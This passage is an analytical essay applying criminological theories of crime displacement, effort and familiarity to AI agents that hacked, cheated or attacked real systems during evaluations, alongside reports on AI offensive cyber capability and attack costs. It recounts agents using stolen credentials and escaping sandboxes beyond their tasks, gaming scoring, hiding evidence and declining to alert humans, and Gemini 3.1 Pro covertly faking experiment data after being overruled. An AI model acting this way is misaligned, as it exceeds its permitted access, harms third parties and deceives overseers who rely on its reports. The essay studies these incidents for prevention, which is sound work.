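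Some agents held back completely. Wijk and colleagues describe one that read on the board about the Hugging Face attack, judged it malicious and stayed away. Another, quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid, called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't". Partial restraint was a little more common. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials to look around.

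Agents sometimes restrained each other. One found email credentials in a system that the agents had broken into and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the agents' board, then dropped the plan when a second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people). Agents could also encourage each other to go ahead. An agent on the same board hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

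Others stopped because the next step did not seem worth it. One agent had prepared a script to interfere with the scoring of its own task. It deleted the script after estimating that it had a less than 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20 percent chance of ruining its submission. After another agent tried to force its sandbox to restart and never came back, the rest warned each other not to repeat the experiment and became much more careful about similar attempts.

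In Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised a real company but continued, treating its ability to reach the system as permission to attack. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, clearer signs that an attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 attack less often.

An agent can also stop and tell someone. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others wrote that they had no way to reach anyone, though they had not looked for a way. OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the incident, and it now rewards agents for stopping safely.

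In two simulated cases, blocked agents responded differently. When Claude Opus 4.5 was prevented from escalating a safety concern, it gave the evidence to an employee who could raise it. This resembles the addicted burglar who borrows money after a failed burglary, since the agent found an acceptable way to the same end. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another model, but the people in charge overruled it. It then substituted dummy data to make the experiment appear to have worked, and in 11 of 20 runs it did this covertly.

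### Testing theories of crime on the incidents

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and compared them with 11 families of theories, mostly from criminology. They rated a theory a "fit" if a primary source directly documented what the theory describes, "partial" if they had to infer it or found it only in controlled settings, and a "breakdown" if the incidents contradict an assumption the theory needs. These are some of their ratings.

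| Theory | Its explanation of crime | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Routine activity | A likely offender meets a suitable target that nobody is effectively guarding | Fit |
| Differential opportunity | Offenders need illegitimate means within reach | Fit |
| Strain | People are under pressure to reach a goal and lack permitted means | Partial |
| Bounded rational choice | Offenders weigh effort, risk and reward with limited information | Partial |
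| Perceptual deterrence | People offend less when they believe that punishment is likely | Partial |
| Social control | People offend when their bonds to others and to society are weak | Breakdown |

The theories that fit best depend least on the offender's mind. Routine activity theory takes the offender's motive for granted and focuses on whether the people who were supposed to be watching did so. In most of these incidents, someone did not. Theories based on feelings or attachments have little to apply to. Self-control theory fits badly because it predicts impulsive, short-sighted offenders, while the agents in Anthropic's incidents each worked for between 10 and 34 hours. Lemieux and Abouzeid call persistence the defining feature of the record.

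They rate rational choice as only partial because the developer and the victims bear the consequences and the agent bears none. The claim that the agent bears none is too strong. The agent that deleted its script was weighing the loss of its own submission, and the agents that warned each other about forced restarts were trying to avoid those restarts. These agents risked failed tasks and lost runs rather than prison and shame. The right side of the switching condition is therefore not empty for them, though its contents differ from a burglar's.

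Lemieux and Abouzeid also identify three "displacement-like sequences": the new message board at OpenAI, the edited history in the AISI case, and the switch to a test server in Australia. The original reports do not use that description. Lemieux and Abouzeid expect agents to move when blocked, so they recommend checking for displacement after every new countermeasure.

The Australian case is the most convincing example of displacement of the three, because an agent met an obstacle and within minutes was getting the same file from somewhere else. In the AISI case, editing the history was closer to hiding evidence than to displacement, and the agent considered the new identity but didn't adopt it. In the message board case, different agents were involved before and after the block. Lemieux and Abouzeid put the gap there at four days, counting from the crash, but the new board appeared two days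 after the rebuilt service came online.

### Rival explanations

This behavior can be explained without a theory of crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward, explains the Hugging Face attack and the invented earnings data at least as well as strain theory does. In their view, strain theory mainly adds another way to intervene. Besides correcting the reward, developers could make sure that an agent has a permitted way forward.

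Faulty test environments could also explain much of the behaviour. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it revised this explanation, though the facts about who did what had not changed, and concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation.

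Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed in a similar way. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributed the behaviour to the assignment: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, was more worried, because similar behaviour had appeared at several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their sandbox, Anthropic's were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI's were connected on purpose. In all three cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents.

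Mitchell's explanation fits the hacking exercises but not the agents that Transluce found, whose job was to fetch statistics. Those agents made fairly weak, unsuccessful attacks, but they did so after only a failed request.

Task difficulty seems to matter a good deal. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. This fits the idea that an agent with no honest solution will keep looking for a dishonest one. However, agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked, so those with hard tasks may have had more time to find it. AISI's results also suggest that this explanation is incomplete. A mistake in some of its instructions led agents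 to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved in the same way with correct instructions.

The first section suggested that a task-driven agent's demand might be close to inelastic when its task has no honest solution. Later experiments by OpenAI count against this. They measured how often a model breaks into outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If so, the agents' tendency to break in depended mostly on how OpenAI had set them up. The result does not show what the agents that still break in would do if they were blocked again.

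### Why the incidents give no displacement rate

To calculate a displacement rate, we need to know how many agents were blocked and how many of those then tried something else illegitimate. The reports describe in detail the agents that tried something else, but give little data on how many were blocked in total.

AISI comes closest, because it reports how many runs it carried out. Agents overstepped in 10 of the 122 runs, about 8 percent. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. But these are rates of misconduct per run, and AISI does not report in how many runs agents met an obstacle, or what the agents that did not overstep did when they met one. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

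The figure of more than 90 percent from the Hugging Face attack is even less suitable, because it describes agents that had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and only about 1,200 used the board. The others may have solved their tasks, given up or cheated alone.

Selection makes this worse. An incident enters the record only if somebody notices and discloses it, and nobody has a reason to write up an agent that meets a block and reports that it could not finish. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their 18 incidents include no documented negative cases. The record also probably misses some agents that switched, since OpenAI's monitoring covered only 20 percent of the samples in the training runs behind two of the reported cases, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. More agents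 probably switched than the record suggests, and certainly many more stopped.

The conditions were also unusual, because AISI and OpenAI had both turned off safeguards that their agents would have had in ordinary use. Some agents stated that they were in a simulation, and AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent may treat a victim it believes is part of an exercise differently from one it knows is real. This explanation is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task, and none concluded that it was an intended part of it. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

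Even these transcripts are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect why it acted. The transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

There is no AI figure to compare with what blocked burglars told interviewers, but an experiment could supply one. Researchers would give many agents the same task in a sealed environment, close one route for a random half of them, and count how many stop, how many report the problem and how many try something forbidden. They would need to repeat the experiment under the same safeguards with tasks that have a permitted solution and tasks that do not, a comparison that Lemieux and Abouzeid also call for.

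## Effort: the cost of searching and trying again

Until researchers run such an experiment, the best way to guess what blocked AI agents would do is to take the limits on human offenders one at a time. Effort is the easiest to estimate. A burglar who spends an evening choosing a house and then finds a new lock on the door has lost the evening. If he looks for another house, it will be later at night, and he will be more tired and less sure of himself. Some of Bennett and Wright's burglars took a failure as bad luck and did nothing more that day. Offenders also tend to follow the principle of least effort, choosing the least troublesome of the targets that look about equally good. The targets left to a blocked offender are therefore often ones he has already passed over.

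Limited hours and fatigue make each further attempt more burdensome, so they belong on the right side of the switching condition. Discouragement belongs on the left side because it lowers the offender's estimate of his chance of success. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but after ten failures it can still conclude that an eleventh attempt isn't worth making. The agent that deleted its scoring script because it judged the script not worth the risk reasoned in much the same way.

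### Hackers who avoid work

Breaking into a website can take a lot of effort, even though moving from one site to another takes almost none. A hacker usually needs an exploit, a program or set of commands that takes advantage of a software flaw, and writing a reliable one is slow, skilled work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, do not eventually use every serious flaw, contrary to what security standards have often assumed. Earlier research they cite found mass attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then listed in public databases.

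In their model, a new exploit is expensive to develop, while an old one costs very little to keep using. Income from the old exploit declines slowly as people update their computers, and the attacker waits until it has fallen far enough to justify the cost of a new one. The value of a new exploit depends on how many additional computers it opens up. Suppose an exploit already works on 300,000 computers running version 7 of some program. A second exploit for version 7 would open the same computers and earn nothing extra, but an exploit for version 8, which runs on 200,000 other computers, might be worth writing.

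Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data from the security company Symantec, whose software had recorded attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first, a different flaw in the same version of the software, or a flaw in another version. For every type of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw. A new flaw became more likely than the old one only after around 800 days, and when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20 percent of cases. The exploit kits that criminals sell each other fit this pattern, since *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that recent kits contained only three or four exploits each.

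The one clear exception in the Symantec data involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. They were so similar that attackers could make the second exploit by rearranging the code of the first, and attackers used both. Although it covers only one pair of flaws, this is probably the most relevant result for AI, because it shows what mass attackers did when a second method took almost no extra work. Allodi and colleagues also note that the all-powerful attacker assumed in security standards is a special case of their model, in which the cost of a new exploit is zero.

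If they are right, there is little tactical displacement among mass attackers. A company can block the one exploit in circulation and leave other flaws in the same software unrepaired, and most mass attackers won't go looking for them. This works only because these attackers respond to the whole population of computers, so one company's filter makes no difference to their income. If most companies installed the same filter, the old exploit would stop making money and somebody would write a new one.

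Aversion to work could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of time among a handful of skilled programmers, or difficulty in buying the other components of an attack. Allodi and colleagues doubt the programmer shortage because many sellers compete in the underground markets, but they cannot identify individual attackers from their data. Their model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, and it does not apply to groups that spend months on one valuable target.

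### Why attacks have to pay on average

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year when so many would be easy to attack. They answer that someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit across all of them, including those who yield nothing. In their example, an attacker could get into some bank accounts by knowing the name of the customer's dog, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

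Whether an attack is profitable can depend heavily on the cost of effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding one dog's name takes $1 of work, that the name opens one account in 1,000, and that an account yields $200. The attacker spends $1,000 for every $200 he steals. If software can find each name for five cents, he spends only $50 to steal the same $200, so the attack becomes profitable even though nobody's password is any weaker.

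Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take work on each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he needs victims who are worth much more than average, and he has to be able to recognise them. An AI agent can work on each victim individually at closer to the cost of a mass attack, which would make many people of average means worth targeting.

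Attackers also waste effort on people who respond but never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that an implausible story can help the scammer because only the most gullible people reply, so he spends his time on them. He also shows that as good victims become rarer, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack drops sharply. Both results depend on each false lead taking substantial effort. If software handles the correspondence, the scammer can use a more plausible story and handle many more replies that never lead to payment.

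Software with few users has had similar protection. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If each user is worth $1 to an attacker, the smaller program is worth $10,000, so he will ignore it if the exploit costs $20,000. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, he has a reason to attack. Reducing the cost of effort therefore gives a blocked attacker more targets worth attacking, as well as making it easier to switch to them.

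### What an attempt costs an AI attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the latest cost figures in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional research company, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, with no guidance from AISI on how to do it.

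| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

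Both successful models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, far less than a skilled human hacker could earn in legal work. They can also run without rest, and GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost 43 hours, longer than most people can work without sleep. An operator who wants to attack 50 networks can start 50 instances at once and have the results within days. Computing then costs 50 times as much, but the operator doesn't have to recruit and train 50 people.

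Attempts that take little effort are useful even to an attacker who usually fails. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Airbus Protect (2026) notes that it succeeded in only 30 percent of its attempts, which would be a terrible record for a defender but is quite good for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83 percent after five attempts and 97 percent after ten, whereas a human team might well give up after four failures.

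Real attempts are not fully independent, however, because whatever defeated the first attempt may also defeat the next. Repetition doesn't help when the chance of success is zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol's chance on Zero Energy seems to have been close to zero. It is less clear how much an attacker would gain by giving each attempt more computing. AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. So far, the better model has mattered more than the budget, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network for 61 percent less than GPT-6 Astra.

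*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways the test also made the attackers' work easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion, so an agent could keep trying for 15 hours. The figures also leave out the search for a target, because AISI told the agents which network to attack.

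### Cheaper attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have already used AI agents to save work. In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described an operation to steal login credentials in bulk. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker took over an organisation's cloud computers and gave an AI coding tool a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents planned the operation, built the software and carried it out in less than six hours. They fixed problems along the way and took thousands of credentials from other organisations. A person still started the operation and wrote or obtained the instructions, but the work the agents did would normally have needed a larger group.

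In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first intrusion campaign to run from start to finish without human intervention. Investigators found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that combines several AI agents (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system watches for security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update repairs, writes an exploit, and launches it at computers that have not yet installed the update. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

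Allodi and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their mass attackers were slow to write exploits for new flaws and kept using old exploits for years, whereas exploit_agent starts on a new exploit whenever a suitable update appears. If such systems become common, a company that blocks one exploit can no longer count on attackers being too lazy to write another. But this is a single campaign, and it was labeled a pilot in one of its files.

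Google's other figures are harder to interpret. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have caused some of the increase, but the count does not show how much. After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

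Neither operation is direct evidence of displacement, because Google does not report what the attackers did after a target resisted. The closest evidence comes from other tools, originally meant for testing a company's own defences, that criminals and suspected state groups now use in intrusions. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that these tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics depending on how the target responds. This change of tactics is tactical displacement within a single attack, and it requires no further effort from the operator.

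### A threshold or familiar weaknesses

Google's November report, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", came with a statement that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. A week later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more measured account in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But according to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. It also said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

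Google and the NCSC disagree less than their headlines suggest. Like the NCSC, Google says the mechanics of the intrusions have stayed the same. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, says in Matthews (2026), *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, that attackers mostly go after known, unrepaired flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale." Both organisations describe attacks that now take less effort, but Google emphasises that people no longer have to direct every step, while the NCSC emphasises that defenders already know how to stop the attacks.

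The NCSC also says the new tools matter even when attackers learn no new techniques, because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures, and are cheap to run in large numbers. A human intruder who finds the obvious ways in closed may leave before he discovers a password that someone forgot to delete years ago. An AI agent can check every possibility, so it may find the password within minutes. Many organisations have probably relied, without realising it, on intruders giving up early.

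The NCSC's tone has since changed. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). The new post doesn't contradict the earlier one, because it describes what the most advanced models can do, while the earlier post described attacks that criminals were already making, mostly with freely available tools and cheap models. If criminals get access to similarly advanced models without safeguards, the earlier reassurance that they use only familiar weaknesses may not hold for long.

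Operators still seem to choose the targets that take the least effort. Those with cheap agents could in principle attack well-defended networks, but most still look for known flaws and stolen passwords. The rational choice perspective would predict this, because lower costs make more targets worth attacking but the easiest are still the most profitable.

### The effort that remains

Computing is cheap compared with skilled labour, but $168 is still a lot to spend on a victim who might yield $100. The developer or user pays for a task-driven agent's computing, and the agent gives up no other use of its time by continuing, whereas a burglar could be at home or at work. The agent's effort is therefore limited by the length of the run or the budget that someone has set. A developer can make such an agent give up sooner by lowering that budget, but this would also stop some agents from finishing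 difficult but legitimate work.

False leads are a second cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) models the use of AI to find flaws for defenders, and separates the cost of producing reports from the cost of checking and reproducing them and removing duplicates. A simplified version for an attacker is:

**cost per working exploit = (cost of writing one + cost of testing one) ÷ share that work**

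Suppose an AI system writes exploits for $1 each, a skilled person tests them for $20 each, and 5 percent of them work. Each working exploit then costs 21 ÷ 0.05 = $420. If the cost of writing falls to ten cents, the total falls only to $402, because testing accounts for nearly all of it. If software also does the testing for $1 each, the total falls to $22.

This happened in an earlier campaign run largely by an AI agent. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that the agent regularly exaggerated its achievements, for example by claiming access it did not have. People had to check whether the stolen credentials worked, which slowed the campaign down. Attackers can avoid some of this checking by launching an exploit and seeing what happens, as exploit_agent does, whereas defenders have to convince the software's maker that a flaw is real and help repair it safely. But failed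 attempts leave traces, and Google and the NCSC say that the current tools are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

The attacker also has to turn access into gain. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* attributes the popularity of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, partly to how little work this step takes. Ransomware works on almost any computer that stores data, and criminals can get the tools ready-made. Most attackers do not look for the document that would be worth the most to a particular victim, because reading everyone's files takes too long. An AI agent could read them, so turning access into gain may also take less effort, though the effort will probably fall more slowly where the attacker has to negotiate with a victim or find a buyer. A task-driven agent does not need this step, because the file or answer it takes is already what its task required.

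### The burglar's sum with cheaper effort

The burglar in the first section expected to gain $300 from a row of offices and faced costs of $470. Suppose a criminal with the same prospects uses an AI agent to break into the offices' computers instead. Finding a suitable office now costs $2 instead of $100, and making the attempt costs $5 instead of $20. To isolate the effect of effort, the other costs stay at $150 for learning how the offices work and $200 for the expected punishment. The total is $357, which is still more than the $300 gain, so the criminal gives up.

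Even if searching and trying were free, the remaining costs in this case would come to $350. The $5 figure for an attempt also assumes an easy target. If the offices were as hard to break into as Zero Energy and the attempt cost $168, the total would be $520, more than the human burglar faced. A small business with good security and little worth stealing may therefore still be too expensive for an AI to attack.

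If an attacker has many similar targets and what he learns about one office applies to the next, he pays the $150 cost of learning only once. Without AI, each office costs him another 100 + 20 + 200 = $320 and brings in $300, so he loses more with every office he adds. With the agent, each office costs 2 + 5 + 200 = $207, and he makes $93 on each before the cost of learning. Two offices bring in $600 and cost 150 + 2 × 207 = $564, so an attacker who would give up on one office would go ahead with two.

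## Familiarity: knowing the place and the target

The criminal in the last example had to spend $150 learning how an office works, however cheaply his software searched. A burglar who stays near home has much less to learn, because he already knows the area from living there. The criminologists Patricia and Paul Brantingham call the places a person regularly visits, and the routes between them, his activity space. His awareness space is the area he can normally see from those places and routes, and in their theory he commits crimes where there are attractive targets within it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also counts the areas around former homes and workplaces, and around the homes of friends and relatives, as part of his awareness space.

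### Where offenders go

In *A Sentimental Journey to Crime*, Bernasco (2010) tested whether offenders return to places where they used to live. He combined police records from the area around The Hague with past addresses from the Dutch population register, so he did not have to rely on offenders' memories. The 3,784 people in his sample had committed 7,179 burglaries, robberies, assaults and thefts from vehicles. For each crime, he compared the postcode area the offender chose with the roughly 4,000 areas available, allowing for differences in population, poverty and urbanisation.

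| Offender's link to the area | Odds of choosing it, compared with a similar area where he never lived |
|---|---|
| Has lived there for more than two years | 41.9 times |
| Has lived there for less than two years | 19.5 times |
| Used to live there, for more than two years | 11.7 times |
| Used to live there, for less than two years | 5.8 times |
| Moved away less than two years ago | 10.6 times |
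| Moved away more than two years ago | 7.5 times |

Offenders are more likely to choose an area the longer they have lived there, and this effect weakens after they leave, as we would expect if knowledge of the area attracts them. Even so, 71 percent of the crimes took place in areas where the offender had no recorded address. Each of those areas is less likely to be chosen than one where the offender has lived, but there are thousands of them. The sample may also overrepresent people who offend close to home, because it includes only people the police arrested, and those offenders may be easier to catch.

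An offender might return to his old street to see his brother, rather than because he remembers which back doors are weak. Menting (2016), in *Family Matters*, notes that investigators trying to work out where an offender lives can treat his relatives' homes, like his own, as starting points. If he still visits, his knowledge of the street is current, and Bernasco's figures would overstate how long people remember a place after they stop going there.

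Burglars also learn about an area by committing burglaries there. Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta (2005), in *How Do Residential Burglars Select Target Areas?*, introduced the same method to test whether burglars prefer rich, accessible and poorly guarded areas. *Learning where to offend* later applied it to 3,337 British burglaries to test whether burglars are drawn to areas they have already targeted. Verbora, in *Applications of Environmental Criminology*, summarises several studies of this question and reports that offenders do return to such areas.

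Researchers call the general tendency to offend near home distance decay. Eck's familiarity decay concerns what offenders do after a crime is blocked. In his slides, *A Primer on Crime Displacement & Diffusion of Prevention Benefits*, he predicts that offenders who move will choose the places, times, methods, targets and types of crime most like the old ones. Distance matters mainly because people know less about places further away. Eck adds that if a legal activity is more familiar than the remaining crimes, there will be little or no displacement.

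Familiarity gives a burglar two advantages. He can find a target with less effort because he already knows which houses stand empty in the afternoon, and he is more likely to succeed at the house he picks because he knows about the side gate and the neighbour who works nights. In the switching condition, the first advantage lowers the search and learning costs, and the second raises the chance of success.

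### General and particular knowledge

A burglar learns how houses work and how his own neighbourhood works from the same experience. An AI attacker acquires these two kinds of knowledge separately. It gets most of its general knowledge from training, such as how companies usually arrange their networks or what tends to go wrong in a web application, because people have published so many manuals, programs and reports of flaws. It has to gather particular knowledge of the network, organisation and people it is targeting on the spot, such as which machine holds the payroll, who approves invoices and what the customer's dog is called.

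General knowledge can be enough against simple targets. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 19 models against 300 controlled servers without telling them anything specific about the targets. The best result was a 69.3 percent success rate. This does not measure how often real break-ins would succeed, but it is high for an attacker with no specific knowledge of its targets.

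The two kinds of knowledge cannot always be clearly separated. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper behind the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the flag 36 times, 15 times through the flaw it had been given and 21 times through a different one. It may have discovered those other flaws by examining the programs, or it may have already known about them, since the programs were older versions whose flaws may have appeared in its training data. A target that researchers consider new to the model can therefore already be familiar to it from training.

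Several experiments give particular knowledge to some agents and withhold it from others to measure how much it helps. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. At the lowest level of information, agents received only a starting address. At the next, they also learned which pages had flaws, or how a network was laid out. At the highest, they learned what type of flaw each page had, or received specific hints about the network's weaknesses. The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1 percent of the web tasks with only the address and 33 percent with more specific hints. Inside the networks, its rate rose from 31.7 to 46.3 percent.

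The hints doubled its success rate on the web tasks, but it still failed two thirds of them. An attacker who knows where the weakness is may lack the skill to exploit it.

A software update can also act as a hint, because it changes the faulty part of the program. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave agents programs in the compiled form that users install, without the readable source code. On 20 tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 broke into two programs when it had only the faulty version and five when it also had the repaired one. With so few tasks, the difference could be luck. Comparing the versions sometimes led the agent directly to the flaw and sometimes showed it that its first idea was unsuitable. When agents failed, they had often made the program crash but could get no further, or had stuck to an idea that could not work.

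A local burglar can skip the search for a target, which can be harder than the attack itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares AI agents facing a single vulnerable machine with agents that had to find it among harmless and well-protected ones. Many agents that could attack the lone machine struggled when they had to find it first, because they searched the network inefficiently or got stuck investigating machines with nothing wrong with them.

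### Agents and professionals in the same strange network

In the best-known comparison of AI agents with human experts, neither group knew the target network beforehand. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for weaknesses in a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, their own system, in which one model supervises others and a separate component checks their findings. Everyone started with a student's level of access. The scores combined how hard each weakness was to find and exploit with how much damage it could do.

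One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reported weaknesses were real. Another version, built on a different model, beat five professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were real. The best of the other agents beat two professionals. Two other agents refused the task, and one never got beyond its early exploration.

The only professional who beat ARTEMIS had explored the network from outside before the researchers gave him his equipment. Lin and colleagues attribute his faster progress to this familiarity. He may also have been the best hacker in the group, so this one case doesn't prove much, but it is what the theory predicts.

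ARTEMIS and the professionals failed in different ways. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, while ARTEMIS reported only minor problems in the same tool and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the ten professionals could, because their modern browsers would not open its page. ARTEMIS used text commands, so it could get around that restriction.

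Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four weaknesses it had missed if it was given hints. They gave one version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each. It found at least three of the four with the most detailed hints, and at most one when told only which machine to examine. The paper's text and its table disagree about the remaining case. They conclude that ARTEMIS mainly had trouble recognising where a weakness was, since it could usually exploit the ones it recognised. However, they did only one run at each level, and more detailed hints did not always help.

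The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved activity they would normally have blocked. Agents and professionals could therefore explore more freely than a real intruder, who would risk detection by exploring.

A later comparison was less favourable to AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts*, reports on a study by the security companies NetSPI and Synack that compared 22 agent configurations with 425 human assessments of five web applications. People outperformed the best agents by 23 percentage points, and no configuration working alone consistently matched them. The two studies used different targets and scores, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Web applications may also suit people better, because people can use them as a customer would and notice odd behaviour.

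GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on AISI's Zero Energy network, a result more recent than either study. This suggests that the latest models can learn enough about an unfamiliar network on their own, and that some of the older failures were probably due to the limits of particular models. A strong agent still has to explore, but a lack of local knowledge now seems more likely to delay it than to stop it.

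### What takes the place of distance

An AI attacker can reach a server in Lima as easily as one in Leeds, so a curve based on miles would be flat. Eck's version of the hypothesis suggests that a better measure is how much a system differs from those the model already knows. By this measure, a popular web application would be near, while a warehouse program that an employee wrote 20 years ago and never documented would be far. If so, an agent blocked at one company would be most likely to succeed at another company that runs the same software, wherever that company is.

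This map need not match a person's. In Lin and colleagues' study, the professionals had more trouble than ARTEMIS reaching the old server, but less trouble reaching the remote-control tool.

AI models have had some success in tests against industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories, though these should be fairly unfamiliar targets because most programmers never touch one. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on such a system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and AISI's 32-step company simulation in six of ten. In an earlier result, Alias Robotics' *Dragos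 OT CTF 2025*, the company's account of its own product, reports that its automated agent solved 32 of 34 challenges in an industrial security contest.

These results don't show a steep decline. The gap between three and six successes could reflect a difference in difficulty between the two simulations. Both were small networks without active defenders, and the agent started with access. Contest designers also tend to use equipment that people have written about. A factory with machines from several decades and no accurate plan of its network could be much less like anything in a model's training.

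Researchers could test whether an AI attacker's success rate falls as a network becomes less familiar by replacing the network's common software, in steps, with private programs of the same quality and measuring the success rate at each step. I suspect the rate would be nearly flat across well-documented systems and then drop, though more gradually for models that explore well.

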